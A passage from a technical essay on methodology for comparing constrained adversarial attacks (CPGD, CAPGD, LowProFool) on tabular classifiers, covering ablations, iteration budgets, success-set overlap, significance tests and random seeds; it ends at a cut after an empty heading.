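The code is worth checking before repeating the comparison. TabularBench's reference documentation lists CAPGD, with ten steps and both starts switched on, but has no entry for CPGD. TabularBench's *Attacks*, a guide to adding attacks to the library, recommends CAPGD as an example but links to a file named cpgd.py. The guide also says that the library's attacks follow the structure of Torchattacks, so the default step size and starting point are worth checking too.

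### Removing parts of CAPGD

In the 2024 paper's ablation study, the researchers removed one component of CAPGD at a time and reran the attack. The table shows the robust accuracies in per cent. It leaves out CTU because no version of CAPGD had any effect on that dataset.

| Dataset | Architecture | Full CAPGD | Original start only | Random start only | No repair at each iteration | No adaptive step |
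|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | TabTransformer | 10.9 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 10.9 | 34.6 |
| URL | RLN | 12.6 | 14.8 | 14.9 | 12.7 | 30.2 |
| URL | VIME | 56.3 | 56.9 | 58.1 | 56.3 | 65.2 |
| URL | STG | 72.6 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |
| URL | TabNet | 19.3 | 29.7 | 27.6 | 19.2 | 34.4 |
| LCLD | TabTransformer | 27.1 | 38.0 | 38.0 | 38.3 | 44.4 |
| LCLD | RLN | 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 5.3 | 1.1 |
| LCLD | VIME | 2.6 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 17.9 | 3.6 |
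| LCLD | STG | 55.5 | 56.5 | 58.0 | 59.4 | 59.7 |
| LCLD | TabNet | 6.3 | 10.8 | 33.1 | 30.4 | 7.3 |
| WIDS | TabTransformer | 48.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 48.2 | 64.9 |
| WIDS | RLN | 61.8 | 63.7 | 66.3 | 61.8 | 72.3 |
| WIDS | VIME | 51.4 | 54.1 | 55.6 | 51.4 | 62.9 |
| WIDS | STG | 65.1 | 67.6 | 68.9 | 65.1 | 74.0 |
| WIDS | TabNet | 10.2 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 10.1 | 42.3 |

The version of CAPGD that starts only from the original row is the fairest match for CPGD, because both attacks then run for ten iterations from the same starting point. TabTransformer's robust accuracy on URL is 12.6% under this version and 91.9% under CPGD. Averaged over the 15 settings, robust accuracy is 37.2% under this version, 78.2% under CPGD and 33.3% under the full CAPGD. The second start therefore accounts for only a small part of the 2024 gap between CPGD and CAPGD.

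The original row, which already satisfies the constraints, is a better start than the random point in ten settings and a worse one in four, with one tie. This agrees with a preliminary finding by Simonetto and colleagues in 2021 that their search attack worked better from copies of the original row than from random examples. The difference is largest for TabNet on the loan data, where robust accuracy is 33.1% with the random start alone and 10.8% with the original start alone.

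Removing the adaptive step weakens CAPGD most. Average robust accuracy rises by 11.5 points to 44.8%, and TabNet's on WIDS rises from 10.2% to 42.3%. Simonetto and colleagues don't state which step size they used instead, so an unsuitable replacement could account for part of the increase. Even this weakest version of CAPGD leaves average robust accuracy 33 points lower than CPGD does.

That leaves much of the gap unexplained. Every version in the ablation keeps the momentum and the stored best row, so either could contribute. Removing components one at a time can also hide their effects, because the remaining components can compensate. But CPGD's tiny steps are the obvious candidate. One more run, with CPGD's penalised loss and a fixed step of 0.2, would have tested this directly.

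### More iterations

The preprint also shows the effect of a larger budget by reporting robust accuracy, in per cent, under CPGD and CAPGD after 10 and 100 iterations from a single start.

| Setting | CPGD, 10 | CAPGD, 10 | CPGD, 100 | CAPGD, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 21.8 | 19.3 | 17.2 | 11.0 |
| URL, RLN | 21.7 | 26.6 | 19.5 | 11.6 |
| URL, VIME | 54.7 | 58.2 | 54.6 | 49.3 |
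| LCLD, TabTransformer | 58.4 | 47.7 | 57.6 | 19.3 |
| LCLD, RLN | 1.9 | 26.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| LCLD, VIME | 13.7 | 36.9 | 9.2 | 10.0 |

Which attack comes out ahead depends on the number of iterations. CPGD, as configured in 2023, leads in four of the six settings after 10 iterations, but in only one after 100. It gains little from the extra iterations, while CAPGD improves a great deal, especially on the loan data, as one would expect from an attack that begins with very long steps and needs time to shorten them.

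For TabTransformer on the loan data, the preprint also reports how often each constraint held. At least 95% of the rows that CPGD and CAPGD produced satisfied all nine listed constraints, so most of their failures must have been valid rows that the model still classified correctly. CAPGD's robust accuracy in this setting fell from 47.7% to 19.3% with 100 iterations, so the higher figure reflects a search that stopped too early more than difficulty satisfying the constraints.

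Running an attack for longer doesn't always make it stronger. On URL, CAPGD left TabTransformer with 8.7% robust accuracy after 20 iterations but 11.3% after 50. CAPGD places its checkpoints at fixed fractions of the run, so a 50-iteration run keeps its large steps for more updates, and its first 20 iterations differ from those of a 20-iteration run. The longer run may also replace a valid adversarial row with a later one that has a higher penalised loss.

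The 2024 paper concludes that the number of CAPGD iterations has little effect, but it measures this effect under CAA, not under CAPGD alone. Between 10 and 100 CAPGD iterations, the largest fall in robust accuracy is 3.7 points, for TabNet on WIDS (the paper's text gives 3.5). CAA is a poor measure of CAPGD's improvement because MOEVA attacks every row that CAPGD fails to break. In the preprint, for example, increasing the iterations from 10 to 100 reduced RLN's accuracy on the loan data from 26.5% to 0.3% under CAPGD alone, but only from 0.1% to 0.0% under the preprint's version of the combined attack.

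### Other values of epsilon

The 2024 paper varies epsilon only for CAA. Robust accuracy usually falls steeply as epsilon rises. For STG on URL, it is 81.4% at an epsilon of 0.25, 58.0% at 0.5, 16.1% at 1 and 0.0% at 5. Attacks are easiest to tell apart at intermediate values, because few rows may have a valid adversarial version when epsilon is small, and even a mediocre attack may succeed on most rows when it is large.

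The exceptions include TabTransformer on LCLD, where robust accuracy rises from 2.2% to 7.1% as epsilon goes from 1 to 5. Even if inconsistent constraints caused the rise, CAA missed adversarial rows at epsilon 5 that it had found at epsilon 1. Counting those rows as successes at epsilon 5 too would lower the 7.1% to 2.2% or less.

The preprint's results show which attacks have this problem. For RLN on URL, robust accuracy under CPGD is 56.5% at an epsilon of 0.25, 21.7% at 0.5 and 28.9% at 1. CPGD therefore missed adversarial rows for at least 7.2% of the phishing addresses at the largest epsilon. Under CAPGD, the same model's robust accuracy falls as it should, from 51.8% to 26.6% to 20.8%.

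For this model, CAPGD is ahead at epsilons of 0.25 and 1, and CPGD is ahead at 0.5. Across the six settings, CPGD is ahead in two and tied in one at 0.25, ahead in four at 0.5, and ahead in three at 1. CPGD therefore compares best with CAPGD at 0.5, the usual epsilon.

### AttackBench's method

Researchers who work on images have met the same problems on a larger scale. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) observe that each new gradient attack appears to beat its predecessors, but its designers choose their own models, measures, implementations and budgets. They tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, in over 800 configurations, and found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results. They also found five programming errors in the code of some attacks. CPGD's results in 2023 and 2024 also look as if they came from two rather different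 attacks with the same name.

AttackBench gives every attack an equal budget. It wraps the model in a program that counts the forward and backward passes for each input and stops the attack once the total exceeds a set limit. Counting iterations would not equalize the budgets, because attacks differ in how many passes they need per iteration and in whether they restart. When an attack ends or reaches the limit, AttackBench keeps the best adversarial example from the whole run, even if the attack itself would have returned a later, worse one.

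It then records how far each adversarial example is from the original input and uses these distances to plot a curve of robust accuracy against epsilon. The curve can never rise, because a success at one distance also counts at every larger epsilon. The curve can be used to compare attacks that seek the smallest change, as LowProFool does with its weighted distance, with attacks that search inside a fixed ball, such as CPGD and CAPGD.

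The reference for every attack is an imaginary one that combines the best results of all of them. For each input, it takes the smallest distance that any attack has achieved. The score, called local optimality, is

score = (ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A*)

where ρ is clean accuracy, ε₀ is the smallest epsilon at which the reference breaks every input, A is the area under the attack's curve from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the area under the reference's curve. An attack with no successes has an area of ρε₀ and scores 0. One that always matches the smallest known distance scores 1. Averaging the scores over all the models gives an attack's global optimality, which determines its place in the ranking.

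The figures in the preprint are enough to calculate a rough version of this score. The calculation uses the curves for epsilons up to 1, with straight lines between the published points, and treats the combined attack as the reference. For TabTransformer on URL, the full rectangle has an area of 0.936. The areas under the curves are 0.340 for CPGD, 0.314 for CAPGD and 0.232 for the reference. CPGD therefore scores (0.936 − 0.340) / (0.936 − 0.232) = 0.85, and CAPGD scores 0.88. Scores for the other settings are calculated in the same way, after replacing any rise in a curve with the lower earlier value.

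| Setting | CPGD, 2023 | CAPGD, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| URL, RLN | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| URL, VIME | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| LCLD, RLN | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| LCLD, VIME | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.78 | 0.67 |

With ten iterations each, CPGD was thus the stronger attack overall in 2023, mainly because of two loan models. The score also shows that both attacks were far from the best known result for TabTransformer on the loan data, which a direct comparison of the two would not reveal. But because the score measures distance from the best known result, an attack could score close to 1 and still miss most of the adversarial rows if the reference contained only weak attacks.

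AttackBench's method needs two changes for tabular data. The first is to report running time on the same hardware as well as the number of passes through the model, because a fair comparison of budgets needs both. On CTU in 2023, CPGD took about 1.3 seconds and CAPGD about 11, although both ran ten iterations from one start. On URL and LCLD, their times were mostly similar. CAPGD probably spends the extra time on CTU evaluating the dataset's 360 relations, which a count of model passes leaves out.

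As a second change, researchers would have to choose an upper limit for epsilon before running the attacks, because ε₀ may not exist. An attacker with a large enough epsilon can turn any image into any other, but some rows may have no valid adversarial version at any distance because the attacker cannot change certain features. STG keeps its 95.3% on CTU under CAA even at an epsilon of 5, so the reference curve never reaches zero within the tested range. If no attack succeeds below the chosen limit, the score is zero divided by zero, and the setting has to be left out of the average.

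## Which rows each attack breaks

Suppose two attacks each break 50 of the 100 rows that a model classifies correctly, so robust accuracy is 50% under either one. Running both leaves it at 50% if they break the same rows, but lowers it to zero if they break no rows in common. Telling these cases apart requires a record of which rows each attack broke.

### Comparing two success sets

An attack's success set is the set of original rows it breaks in one setting. Because the set contains the original rows, not the altered ones, two attacks can have the same success set even if one changes the loan amount and the other changes the applicant's income.

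Here is an example with ten rows, all of which the model classifies correctly before the attacks:

| Row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A breaks it | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | | | | |
| Attack B breaks it | | | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | | |

Robust accuracy is 50% under A and 40% under B, so B looks slightly stronger. Both attacks break rows 3, 4 and 5 (the intersection of their success sets, A ∩ B). Only A breaks rows 1 and 2 (the difference A \ B), and only B breaks rows 6, 7 and 8 (B \ A). Together they break rows 1 to 8 (the union A ∪ B), so running both attacks lowers robust accuracy to 20%.

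Jaccard similarity measures how alike two sets are:

Jaccard similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The vertical bars stand for the number of rows in a set. Here the result is 3/8, or 0.375. It would be 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with no row in common.

Simonetto and colleagues use a different measure, coverage:

coverage of A by B = |B| / |A ∪ B|

In the example, B's coverage of A is 6/8, or 0.75, and A's coverage of B is 5/8, or 0.625. B subsumes A when its coverage of A is 1, which happens only if B breaks every row that A breaks. A third attack that broke only rows 3 to 6 would be an example of one that B subsumes. (The paper's text swaps the labels and calls A the covering attack, which contradicts its formula. Simonetto corrects this in a 2024 doctoral thesis.)

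The Jaccard similarity equals the sum of the two coverages minus 1. In the example, 0.75 + 0.625 − 1 = 0.375.

Coverage is misleading when one attack is much stronger than the other. Suppose B breaks 6,600 rows and A breaks 132 others. B's coverage of A is 6,600/6,732, or 98%, although B breaks none of the rows that A breaks. A more informative measure in such cases is the share of the weaker attack's rows that the stronger attack also breaks, |A ∩ B| / |A|, which is zero in this example.

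### The published Venn diagram

Simonetto and colleagues compared the success sets of LowProFool, CPGD and CAPGD. In each of the 20 settings, they pooled each attack's successes over five attack seeds into one set, drew a Venn diagram of the three sets, and counted the rows in each region. They then added up the counts for each region over all 20 settings.

| Attacks that break the row | Rows |
|---|---|
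| CAPGD only | 6,597 |
| CAPGD and CPGD | 132 |
| CAPGD and LowProFool | 3 |
| any other combination | 0 |

CAPGD broke 6,732 rows, including every row that either of the other attacks broke. This total counts a row once for each model on which CAPGD broke it, so a URL that it broke on all five URL models counts five times.

CAPGD's misses total zero across the 20 settings, and because counts can't be negative, it missed nothing in any of them. The totals don't show which settings the other 6,732 successes came from.

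CAPGD breaks all 132 rows that CPGD breaks, so its coverage of CPGD is 1. It also breaks 6,600 rows that CPGD doesn't, so their Jaccard similarity is only 132/6,732, or 0.02.

### Recovering the row counts

The TabularBench documentation doesn't give the number of rows in each setting, but the published results imply it. LowProFool's three successes must come from TabTransformer on LCLD, the only setting where the attack lowers accuracy. Accuracy there drops from 69.5% to 69.2%, which fits a test of 1,000 loans, with 695 classified correctly before the attack and 692 after it.

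CPGD has successes only on URL and WIDS. If URL also has 1,000 rows, CPGD's successes against its five models are 17, 16, 18, 0 and 49, which add up to 100. That leaves 32 of the 132 for WIDS, where CPGD's drops in accuracy add up to 5.1 points, so WIDS should have about 630 rows. Between 600 and 650, only 617 rows would make every WIDS percentage for clean accuracy, CPGD and CAPGD from the original start alone correspond to a whole number of rows. With 617 rows, CPGD has 2, 1, 5, 1 and 23 successes, which add up to the remaining 32.

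The CTU percentages fit 407 rows, which agrees with the test set, where 0.74% of about 55,000 rows are botnet traffic. The four totals also give 1,318 successes for BF*, another search attack. This matches the published diagram for search attacks, and that number was not used to derive WIDS's 617.

The table shows each dataset's number of successes, summed over its five models. The CAPGD figures are averages per run, so their total is lower than the 6,732 rows pooled over five seeds.

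| Dataset | Rows per model | CAPGD | Share of CAPGD's total | CPGD | LowProFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 1,000 | 2,955 | 47% | 100 | 0 |
| LCLD | 1,000 | 2,469 | 39% | 0 | 3 |
| CTU | 407 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| WIDS | 617 | 901 | 14% | 32 | 0 |
| Total | | 6,325 | 100% | 132 | 3 |

The sum gives most weight to the settings where CAPGD does best. In an average run, TabTransformer on URL adds about 827 rows and STG on WIDS adds 77, so the first setting counts nearly 11 times as much. WIDS has a small share partly because it has fewer rows. If the datasets had equal row counts, the shares would be about 43% for URL, 36% for LCLD and 21% for WIDS.

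A Venn diagram also leaves out the rows that no attack broke. Over the 20 settings, the models classified about 12,371 rows correctly before the attacks. All three attacks failed on 5,639 of these, including all 1,952 on CTU. These unbroken rows matter most to anyone looking for an attack that would complement CAPGD.

### How much the overlap shows

The robust accuracies alone don't imply any overlap between the attacks' successes. For TabNet on URL, CAPGD breaks about 741 of the 934 phishing addresses that the model classifies correctly, and CPGD breaks 49, which could all be among the 193 that CAPGD leaves intact. The same is true in each of the other nine settings where CPGD or LowProFool has any success, so the diagram adds information about overlap that the robust accuracies don't provide.

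Chance can't plausibly explain the complete overlap. If CPGD's successes were a random selection of the attacked rows in each setting, an average run of CAPGD would break about 97 of the 132, and pooling five seeds would raise this figure slightly. CAPGD broke all 132, including all 18 for VIME on URL, where an average run breaks only 39% of the attacked rows.

A likely explanation is that CPGD breaks only the easiest rows. Its short steps keep it near the original row, so any row it breaks must be close to the model's decision boundary. CAPGD searches a much larger region around the same row.

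There is less evidence that CAPGD subsumes CPGD and LowProFool than the total of 6,732 suggests, because only the 135 successes of those two attacks could have contradicted the finding. CPGD has 132 of them, including 72 on TabNet and none on the loan dataset, LCLD. LowProFool has the other three, all on LCLD. In ten of the 20 settings, neither attack breaks any rows, so CAPGD subsumes them only trivially.

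CAPGD's true miss rate could also be above zero, even with no misses in 132 rows. If it missed 2% of the rows that CPGD can break, a sample of 132 independent rows would still contain no misses about 7% of the time. And these rows aren't independent, since several models may fail on the same address. CPGD's 100 successes on URL could involve as few as 49 different addresses.

### The claim about all gradient attacks

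In their introduction, Simonetto and colleagues claim that CAPGD's set "subsumes all the examples generated by any other gradient-based method". This claim is much broader than the evidence, because the diagram compares original rows, not the altered examples, and includes only two other gradient attacks, both with very few successes.

The ablation study in the same paper is a harder test, because each reduced version of CAPGD is itself a strong gradient attack. The researchers calculated coverage in both directions, again pooling five seeds. The Jaccard similarities in the last column follow from the two coverages.

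| Version of CAPGD | Coverage by full CAPGD | Coverage of full CAPGD | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| no repair at each iteration | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| random start only | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| original start only | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| no adaptive step | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

Simonetto and colleagues conclude that CAPGD subsumes all these versions "with coverage over 99%", but their definition of subsumption requires a coverage of 1. If they pooled the settings as they did for the Venn diagram, a coverage over 99% that rounds to 0.99 means CAPGD missed about 34 to 68 rows that the reduced version broke. That is few compared with CAPGD's 6,732 successes, and CAPGD is clearly the best version overall. Still, three gradient attacks in the paper break rows that CAPGD doesn't.

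The missed rows also contradict the paper's statement that no component of CAPGD ever stops it from breaking a particular row. Without the adaptive step, the attack misses many rows that full CAPGD breaks, but it also breaks a few that full CAPGD misses. This is expected because a different step size takes the search along a different path, which sometimes leads to a valid adversarial row that the usual path misses.

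The 2023 preprint by Simonetto and colleagues is stronger evidence against the general claim. Whenever CPGD breaks more rows than CAPGD, it must break some that CAPGD misses, so CAPGD cannot subsume it. The share of such rows is at least the difference between the two robust accuracies. The table lists the preprint's settings with the largest differences and gives robust accuracies in per cent.

| Setting | Training | CPGD | CAPGD | Rows that only CPGD breaks |
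|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, VIME | adversarial | 25.3 | 51.7 | at least 26.4% |
| LCLD, RLN | standard | 1.9 | 26.5 | at least 24.6% |
| LCLD, VIME | standard | 13.7 | 36.9 | at least 23.2% |
| URL, RLN | standard | 21.7 | 26.6 | at least 4.9% |
| URL, VIME | standard | 54.7 | 58.2 | at least 3.5% |

These figures compare average runs, so pooling several seeds could change the gaps. They also use an earlier version of CAPGD, but the 2023 version of CPGD still leads the 2024 version of CAPGD by 1.6 points for VIME on URL. If both papers used the same models and rows, as they appear to have done, then out of 1,000 phishing addresses, the older CPGD broke at least 16 that the newer CAPGD missed in an average run.

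CAPGD may miss some of the rows that CPGD breaks, even when it breaks more rows overall. For TabTransformer on the loan data, the preprint reports a combined attack that ran CPGD first, then CAPGD on the remaining rows, and finally MOEVA. CPGD broke 17.3% of the attacked rows, and the preprint states that CAPGD added 15.1%, for a total of 32.4%. CAPGD alone also breaks 32.4%, so on these figures it breaks every row that CPGD breaks. But the preprint also gives the total for the two attacks as 43.3%, which would mean that 10.9% of the attacked rows were broken by CPGD but not by CAPGD. The 43.3% total is more consistent with the other results. The preprint reports that MOEVA then broke 65.5% of the remaining rows, which would bring the combined attack from 43.3% to 80.4%, close to the 80.9% in the main results.

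CPGD's earlier result on loans is another reason for doubt. In its original test, before 2023, it broke 9.85% of the loans despite a smaller epsilon, but it broke none in the 2024 comparison. The networks differ, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, a version of CPGD that broke a tenth of the loans would have provided hundreds of rows for testing subsumption on LCLD.

Many other gradient attacks are missing from the diagram. The five in *TabAttackBench* ignore relations between features and would probably break few loans under the full success test, but they might do better on URL, which has simpler rules. CAPx, the attack by Nishad and colleagues that adjusts the weight of each constraint, is a more serious rival to CAPGD because it takes relations into account. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025) introduces another, TabPGD, which is designed for tabular data and combined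 with constraints mined automatically from the data. Both came out after the 2024 comparison. Showing that CAPGD makes them unnecessary would require running them on the same rows.

The diagram also doesn't show whether the overlap would survive retraining, because each setting has only one trained model. In a related study on images, *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) attacked one model with PGD and tested the altered images on four copies that differed only in training seed. When the changes were small, a sizeable share of the successful images had almost no effect on the copies, so those successes depended on the attacked model's particular weights. With larger changes, most of the images affected the copies too.

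This makes it plausible that some rows move in or out of a success set when the model is retrained, especially at a small epsilon. It doesn't measure that movement directly, because a fresh attack on a retrained copy might find another way to alter the same image. If rows do move, two attacks with nested success sets on one copy might, on another copy, each break a few rows that the other misses.

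### McNemar's test

When two attacks face the same rows, McNemar's test can show whether the difference between their success rates is larger than chance would explain. It ignores the rows that both attacks break and those that neither breaks, because these don't favour either attack. Let b be the number of rows that only attack A breaks and c the number that only attack B breaks. As in the sign test, each of these b + c rows counts as a coin toss, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

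p = 2 × P(at most min(b, c) heads in b + c tosses)

Any result above 1 counts as 1. If c is zero, the formula simplifies to 2 / 2ᵇ. In the ten-row example, A alone breaks two rows and B alone breaks three, so p is 1 and the test gives no evidence that B is stronger.

Whether two attacks differ significantly can depend on how much their successes overlap, which a test that uses only the two success rates ignores. Suppose A breaks 50 of 100 rows and B breaks 56. If B breaks every row that A breaks, then B alone breaks six rows and A alone breaks none, which gives p = 2/64, or 0.03. If they have only 30 broken rows in common, A alone breaks 20 and B alone breaks 26, and p is about 0.46.

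The test clearly separates CAPGD from CPGD in each of the 15 settings where they differ. Among these, CAPGD has the fewest successes in STG on WIDS, where it breaks about 77 rows in an average run. CPGD breaks one row there, and the diagram shows that CAPGD breaks it too. CAPGD alone therefore breaks about 76 rows and CPGD alone breaks none, so p is below 10⁻¹⁸.

The results for CPGD and LowProFool are less decisive. In each of the ten settings where the two attacks differ, one has no successes, so the p-value is 2 / 2ᵇ.

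| Setting | Stronger attack | Split | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabNet | CPGD | 49 to 0 | below 0.001 |
| WIDS, TabNet | CPGD | 23 to 0 | below 0.001 |
| URL, VIME | CPGD | 18 to 0 | below 0.001 |
| URL, TabTransformer | CPGD | 17 to 0 | below 0.001 |
| URL, RLN | CPGD | 16 to 0 | below 0.001 |
| WIDS, VIME | CPGD | 5 to 0 | 0.06 |
| LCLD, TabTransformer | LowProFool | 3 to 0 | 0.25 |
| WIDS, TabTransformer | CPGD | 2 to 0 | 0.5 |
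| WIDS, RLN | CPGD | 1 to 0 | 1 |
| WIDS, STG | CPGD | 1 to 0 | 1 |

Five of CPGD's nine wins are therefore clear on their own. LowProFool's only win could easily be due to the choice of loans.

A small p-value in one setting means that the stronger attack would probably also break more new rows from the same source, against the same trained model. It doesn't show whether the same would hold for other datasets or other copies of the model.

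Pooling all 20 settings into one test would give a meaningless p-value, because the test assumes that every row is an independent trial. CAPGD broke 6,600 rows that CPGD didn't, and CPGD broke none that CAPGD didn't, so the p-value would have almost 2,000 zeros after the decimal point. But if each dataset's five models face the same rows, those 6,600 successes involve at most 2,617 different original rows, the total in URL, LCLD and WIDS. A phishing address with many features that an attacker can change may be easy to break on all five models, and pooling would count it as five separate pieces of evidence.

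It is safer to pool the five models of one dataset by counting, for each original row, how many models each attack fools. If CAPGD fools four models by altering an address and CPGD fools one, that address counts once in CAPGD's favour. The result still applies only to that dataset, so a claim about tables in general must be based on the number of datasets, as with the sign test.

These calculations require a record of whether each attack broke each row, for every model and seed. Researchers who collect these records with TabularBench should run each attack separately. The library's class for combining attacks, ConstrainedMultiAttack, passes each later attack only the rows that the earlier ones failed to break, so it never tests whether the later attack would also have broken the rows already broken.

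## Random seeds: averages, error bars and unions

CAPGD starts one of its two searches from a random point, so it can break a row in one run and miss it in the next. Simonetto and colleagues therefore ran their attacks with five different seeds. They averaged the five runs to get robust accuracy, but for the Venn diagram and the coverage figures they counted every row that an attack broke in any of the five. In their ablation study, three versions of CAPGD rank in opposite orders under these two methods.

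### Four sources of chance

A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, so a second run with the same seed repeats the first. Chance enters the comparison of attacks in four places:

| Source | What it changes | Values in the 2024 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| attack seed | the random point where a search starts | five |
| training seed | the network's initial weights and the order of its training rows | apparently one per setting |
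| data split | which rows train the model and which test it | one |
| choice of rows | which test rows of the critical class the attacks target | one |

CAPGD's default seed in the TabularBench documentation is 0, so five runs with the default settings start from the same point and show no variation. Measuring the variation requires changing the seed between runs.

Simonetto and colleagues don't mention retraining any model with a second seed, and the released library also suggests that they trained each model only once. According to TabularBench's *Models*, a guide to the library's networks, each dataset has 70 pre-trained models, one for each combination of five architectures, seven data augmentation options and two training schemes. The function that loads a model takes the dataset, the architecture and the type of training, but not a training seed. The sample evaluation in TabularBench's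 *Quickstart* loads one named model and prints its clean and robust accuracy without an interval.

The later benchmark, *TabularBench*, doesn't seem to provide a second set of standard models either. Its clean accuracies match those of the earlier comparison to within 0.1 points in all 20 settings, which would be very unlikely if Simonetto and colleagues had retrained the networks.

### What the error bars cover

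TabTransformer has a robust accuracy of 10.9 ± 0.1% on URL under CAPGD. Simonetto and colleagues describe such ranges as 95% confidence intervals in their paper's checklist. The table that compares the three gradient attacks has no intervals, but two other tables give the same CAPGD results with them.

The paper doesn't give the formula. The usual one for the average of k runs is

average ± t · s / √k

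where s is the standard deviation of the runs and t is 2.78 for five runs. If the researchers used it, an interval of ±0.1 means that s is about 0.08 points, or less than one address in 1,000.

This interval describes the average over all possible attack seeds, for one trained model and one set of rows. A single new run varies more than an average of five, so its interval is √6 (about 2.4) times as wide. For TabTransformer on the loan data, where CAPGD's result is 27.1 ± 0.9%, someone who runs the attack once on the same model and loans should expect a figure within about 2.2 points of 27.1%.

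This interval is the right one for some questions, such as whether repair at each iteration makes CAPGD stronger. On URL, TabNet's robust accuracy is 19.2 ± 0.7% against CAPGD without that repair and 19.3 ± 0.6% against full CAPGD. Both versions attacked the same model and the same addresses, so any chance difference between them could come only from the attack seed. There is no sign that repair matters here.

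An interval of ±0.0 can be misleading. The version of CAPGD that starts only from the original row has ±0.0 in every setting because it makes no random choices. On CTU, all versions have ±0.0 because none succeeds. However, zero successes on the 391 rows that TabNet classifies correctly are still consistent with a long-run success rate of up to about 0.8%.

### Sampling error

A different sample of phishing addresses would also give a different result. If p is the robust accuracy as a fraction and n is the number of rows, the 95% interval for this sampling error is approximately

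p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a robust accuracy of 10.9% on 1,000 rows, that is ±1.9 points, about 19 times the published interval. The table below uses the row counts inferred in the previous section.

| Setting | Rows | CAPGD (%) | Interval for attack seeds | Interval for rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL, TabTransformer | 1,000 | 10.9 | ±0.1 | ±1.9 |
| URL, STG | 1,000 | 72.6 | ±0.0 | ±2.8 |
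| LCLD, TabTransformer | 1,000 | 27.1 | ±0.9 | ±2.8 |
| WIDS, TabTransformer | 617 | 48.0 | ±0.3 | ±3.9 |
| WIDS, TabNet | 617 | 10.2 | ±0.3 | ±2.4 |

The formula is unreliable when robust accuracy is near zero. For RLN on the loan data, where robust accuracy is 0.2%, it gives a margin of ±0.3 points, so the interval includes negative values. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative for small proportions, runs from 0.05% to 0.7%.

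The right width for the interval also depends on which addresses the result is meant to describe. The URL test set contains about 1,430 phishing addresses, and the attacks apparently targeted 1,000 of them. The ±1.9-point interval applies to new addresses of the same kind. For robust accuracy on all the phishing addresses in the test set, the interval is only about ±1.1 points, because most of them are already in the sample.

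This error appears in the loan data. In *TabularBench*, Simonetto and colleagues report each model's recall on the full test set, which has about 61,000 unpaid loans, and its clean accuracy on the sample of loans they attacked. VIME catches 67.1% of the unpaid loans in the full set and TabNet 66.8%. In the sample, the order is reversed, with 67.0% for VIME and 67.4% for TabNet. The adversarially trained STG has the largest gap, with 17.2% in the full set and 15.6% in the sample. Running more attack seeds could not reveal these errors, because the errors arise before any attack begins.

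### Comparing two attacks on the same rows

Robust accuracy measured on 1,000 rows is uncertain by two or three percentage points, but a much smaller difference between two attacks can be reliable if both are run on the same rows. A sample with unusually many rows that are hard to attack raises robust accuracy under both attacks, so much of the error cancels when one result is subtracted from the other.

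For TabTransformer on URL, full CAPGD leaves 10.9% and the version with only the original start leaves 12.6%. Their separate sampling intervals, 9.0 to 12.8 and 10.5 to 14.7, overlap considerably. The standard error of the difference on shared rows is

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n

where b and c have the same meaning as in McNemar's test. Full CAPGD includes a search from the original row, so c should be close to zero. If it is exactly zero, then b is 17, the standard error is 0.4 points, and the difference is 1.7 ± 0.8 points. With a separate sample of 1,000 addresses for each attack, the interval would be ±2.8. Reducing that to ±0.8 would take about 12,400 addresses per attack.

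Researchers can remove some of the noise from attack seeds in a similar way. To test the effect of repair, for example, they can run CAPGD with and without it from identical random starting points. Using the same seed may not be enough, because the two versions will diverge if one draws more random numbers than the other. Generating the starting points once and passing them to both versions is safer.

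### Averages and unions answer different questions

The average over seeds estimates how many rows an attack breaks in one run. The union over seeds counts all the rows that it breaks at least once. If an attack breaks a row with probability q in each run, the probability that the row enters the union of k runs is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Probability in one run | Probability over five runs |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 |
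| 0.05 | 0.23 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 1 |

Extra seeds therefore help most with rows that the attack breaks only occasionally. A deterministic attack gains nothing from extra seeds, because its q is 0 or 1 for every row.

Counting every row broken in at least one of several runs can reverse a comparison between attacks. Suppose a deterministic attack breaks 500 of 1,000 rows. A random attack always breaks 300 rows and has a probability of 0.2 of breaking each of another 600. It averages 300 + 0.2 × 600 = 420 successes per run, so the deterministic attack is better on average in a single run. Over five independent runs, the random attack breaks about 300 + 0.672 × 600 = 703 different rows, while the deterministic attack still breaks 500.

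The random attack's error bar would not reveal this. If the attack's success on each row is independent of the others, its number of successes per run has a standard deviation of about 10, and the 95% interval for the average of five runs is about ±1.2 points. A narrow interval shows that the attack breaks a similar number of rows in each run, but they may be different rows.

The union of successes across seeds is the better measure for judging how robust a model is. It includes every success, whichever seed produced it, so it gives a tighter upper bound on true robust accuracy. *Restarts and Ensembles*, a tutorial for the robustness testing library SecML-Torch, takes this approach with images, running PGD from several random starts and keeping the strongest adversarial example for each image.

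But comparing attacks by the union of their successes over several seeds favours those with random starts. As printed, CPGD and LowProFool are deterministic, so extra runs add nothing, whereas CAPGD breaks about 6,325 rows in an average run and 6,732 in at least one of five. Pooling runs in *TabAttackBench* would likewise favour PGD, which starts from a random point, over BIM, which starts from the original row but is otherwise almost the same.

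### The ablation counted both ways

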